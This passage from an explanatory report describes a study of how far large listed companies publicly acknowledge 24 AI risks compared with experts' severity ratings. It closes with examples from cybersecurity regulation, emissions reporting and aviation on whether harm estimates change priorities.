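Even good estimates of tractability would not justify ignoring risks that are hard to mitigate. The researchers note that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation might warrant a different response, such as restricting a technology's use or pausing its development.

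### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues compared the Delphi panel's judgements with what companies say in public. They sampled 200 companies, made up of the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, and recorded which of the 24 risks each company acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it said the risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't describe any response.

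Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%. These were the most and least acknowledged risks among the top 100, along with some that the panel considered especially severe:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
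| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% |
| False or misleading information | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI systems pursuing their own goals | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Centralisation of power | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues found no relationship between how severe experts expected a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With only 23 risks to compare, the 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

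Companies may still have the right priorities. The severity measure was the probability of severe or catastrophic harm to the whole world, but a supermarket chain can do very little about a race between AI developers and a lot about a hiring tool that discriminates. If the aim is to prevent the most harm per dollar, many companies would be right to concentrate on discrimination.

Companies seem to pay attention to their own exposure. The chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the Delphi panel gave its sector's vulnerability to that risk. Even so, companies in sectors that the panel rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

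Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. The omission is harder to excuse in their case because they are among the few companies that could reduce that risk. The sample included only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic.

Publicly acknowledging a risk is only a proxy for mitigating it. A company may manage a risk well and keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage, or mention it in an annual report and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues had hoped to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported a mitigation and only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of the 24 risks.

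The researchers invited 178 companies to correct the record, and 16 replied. The researchers propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on their sector and their role in developing or using AI. Requiring companies to say which mitigation addresses which risk, and how well it works, would help even more.

### Has severity data changed anyone's priorities?

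Clear examples of estimates of harm shaping priorities in AI are hard to find. The closest may be OpenAI's decision in October 2025 to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard safety tests for new models. It announced this alongside estimates of how many users showed worrying signs. The estimates may have influenced the decision, but so may the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed against the company two months earlier.

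A better-documented case comes from software security, where a regulator stopped relying on severity alone. In 2019 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. In 2021 it added a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and set a deadline for fixing each one, regardless of its severity score. CISA explained that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known flaws.

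Evidence from climate reporting suggests that legally requiring companies to publish figures can change their behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

A regulator can have an alarming estimate of harm and still not act on it fully. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to warn their pilots about the fault. That December, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later.
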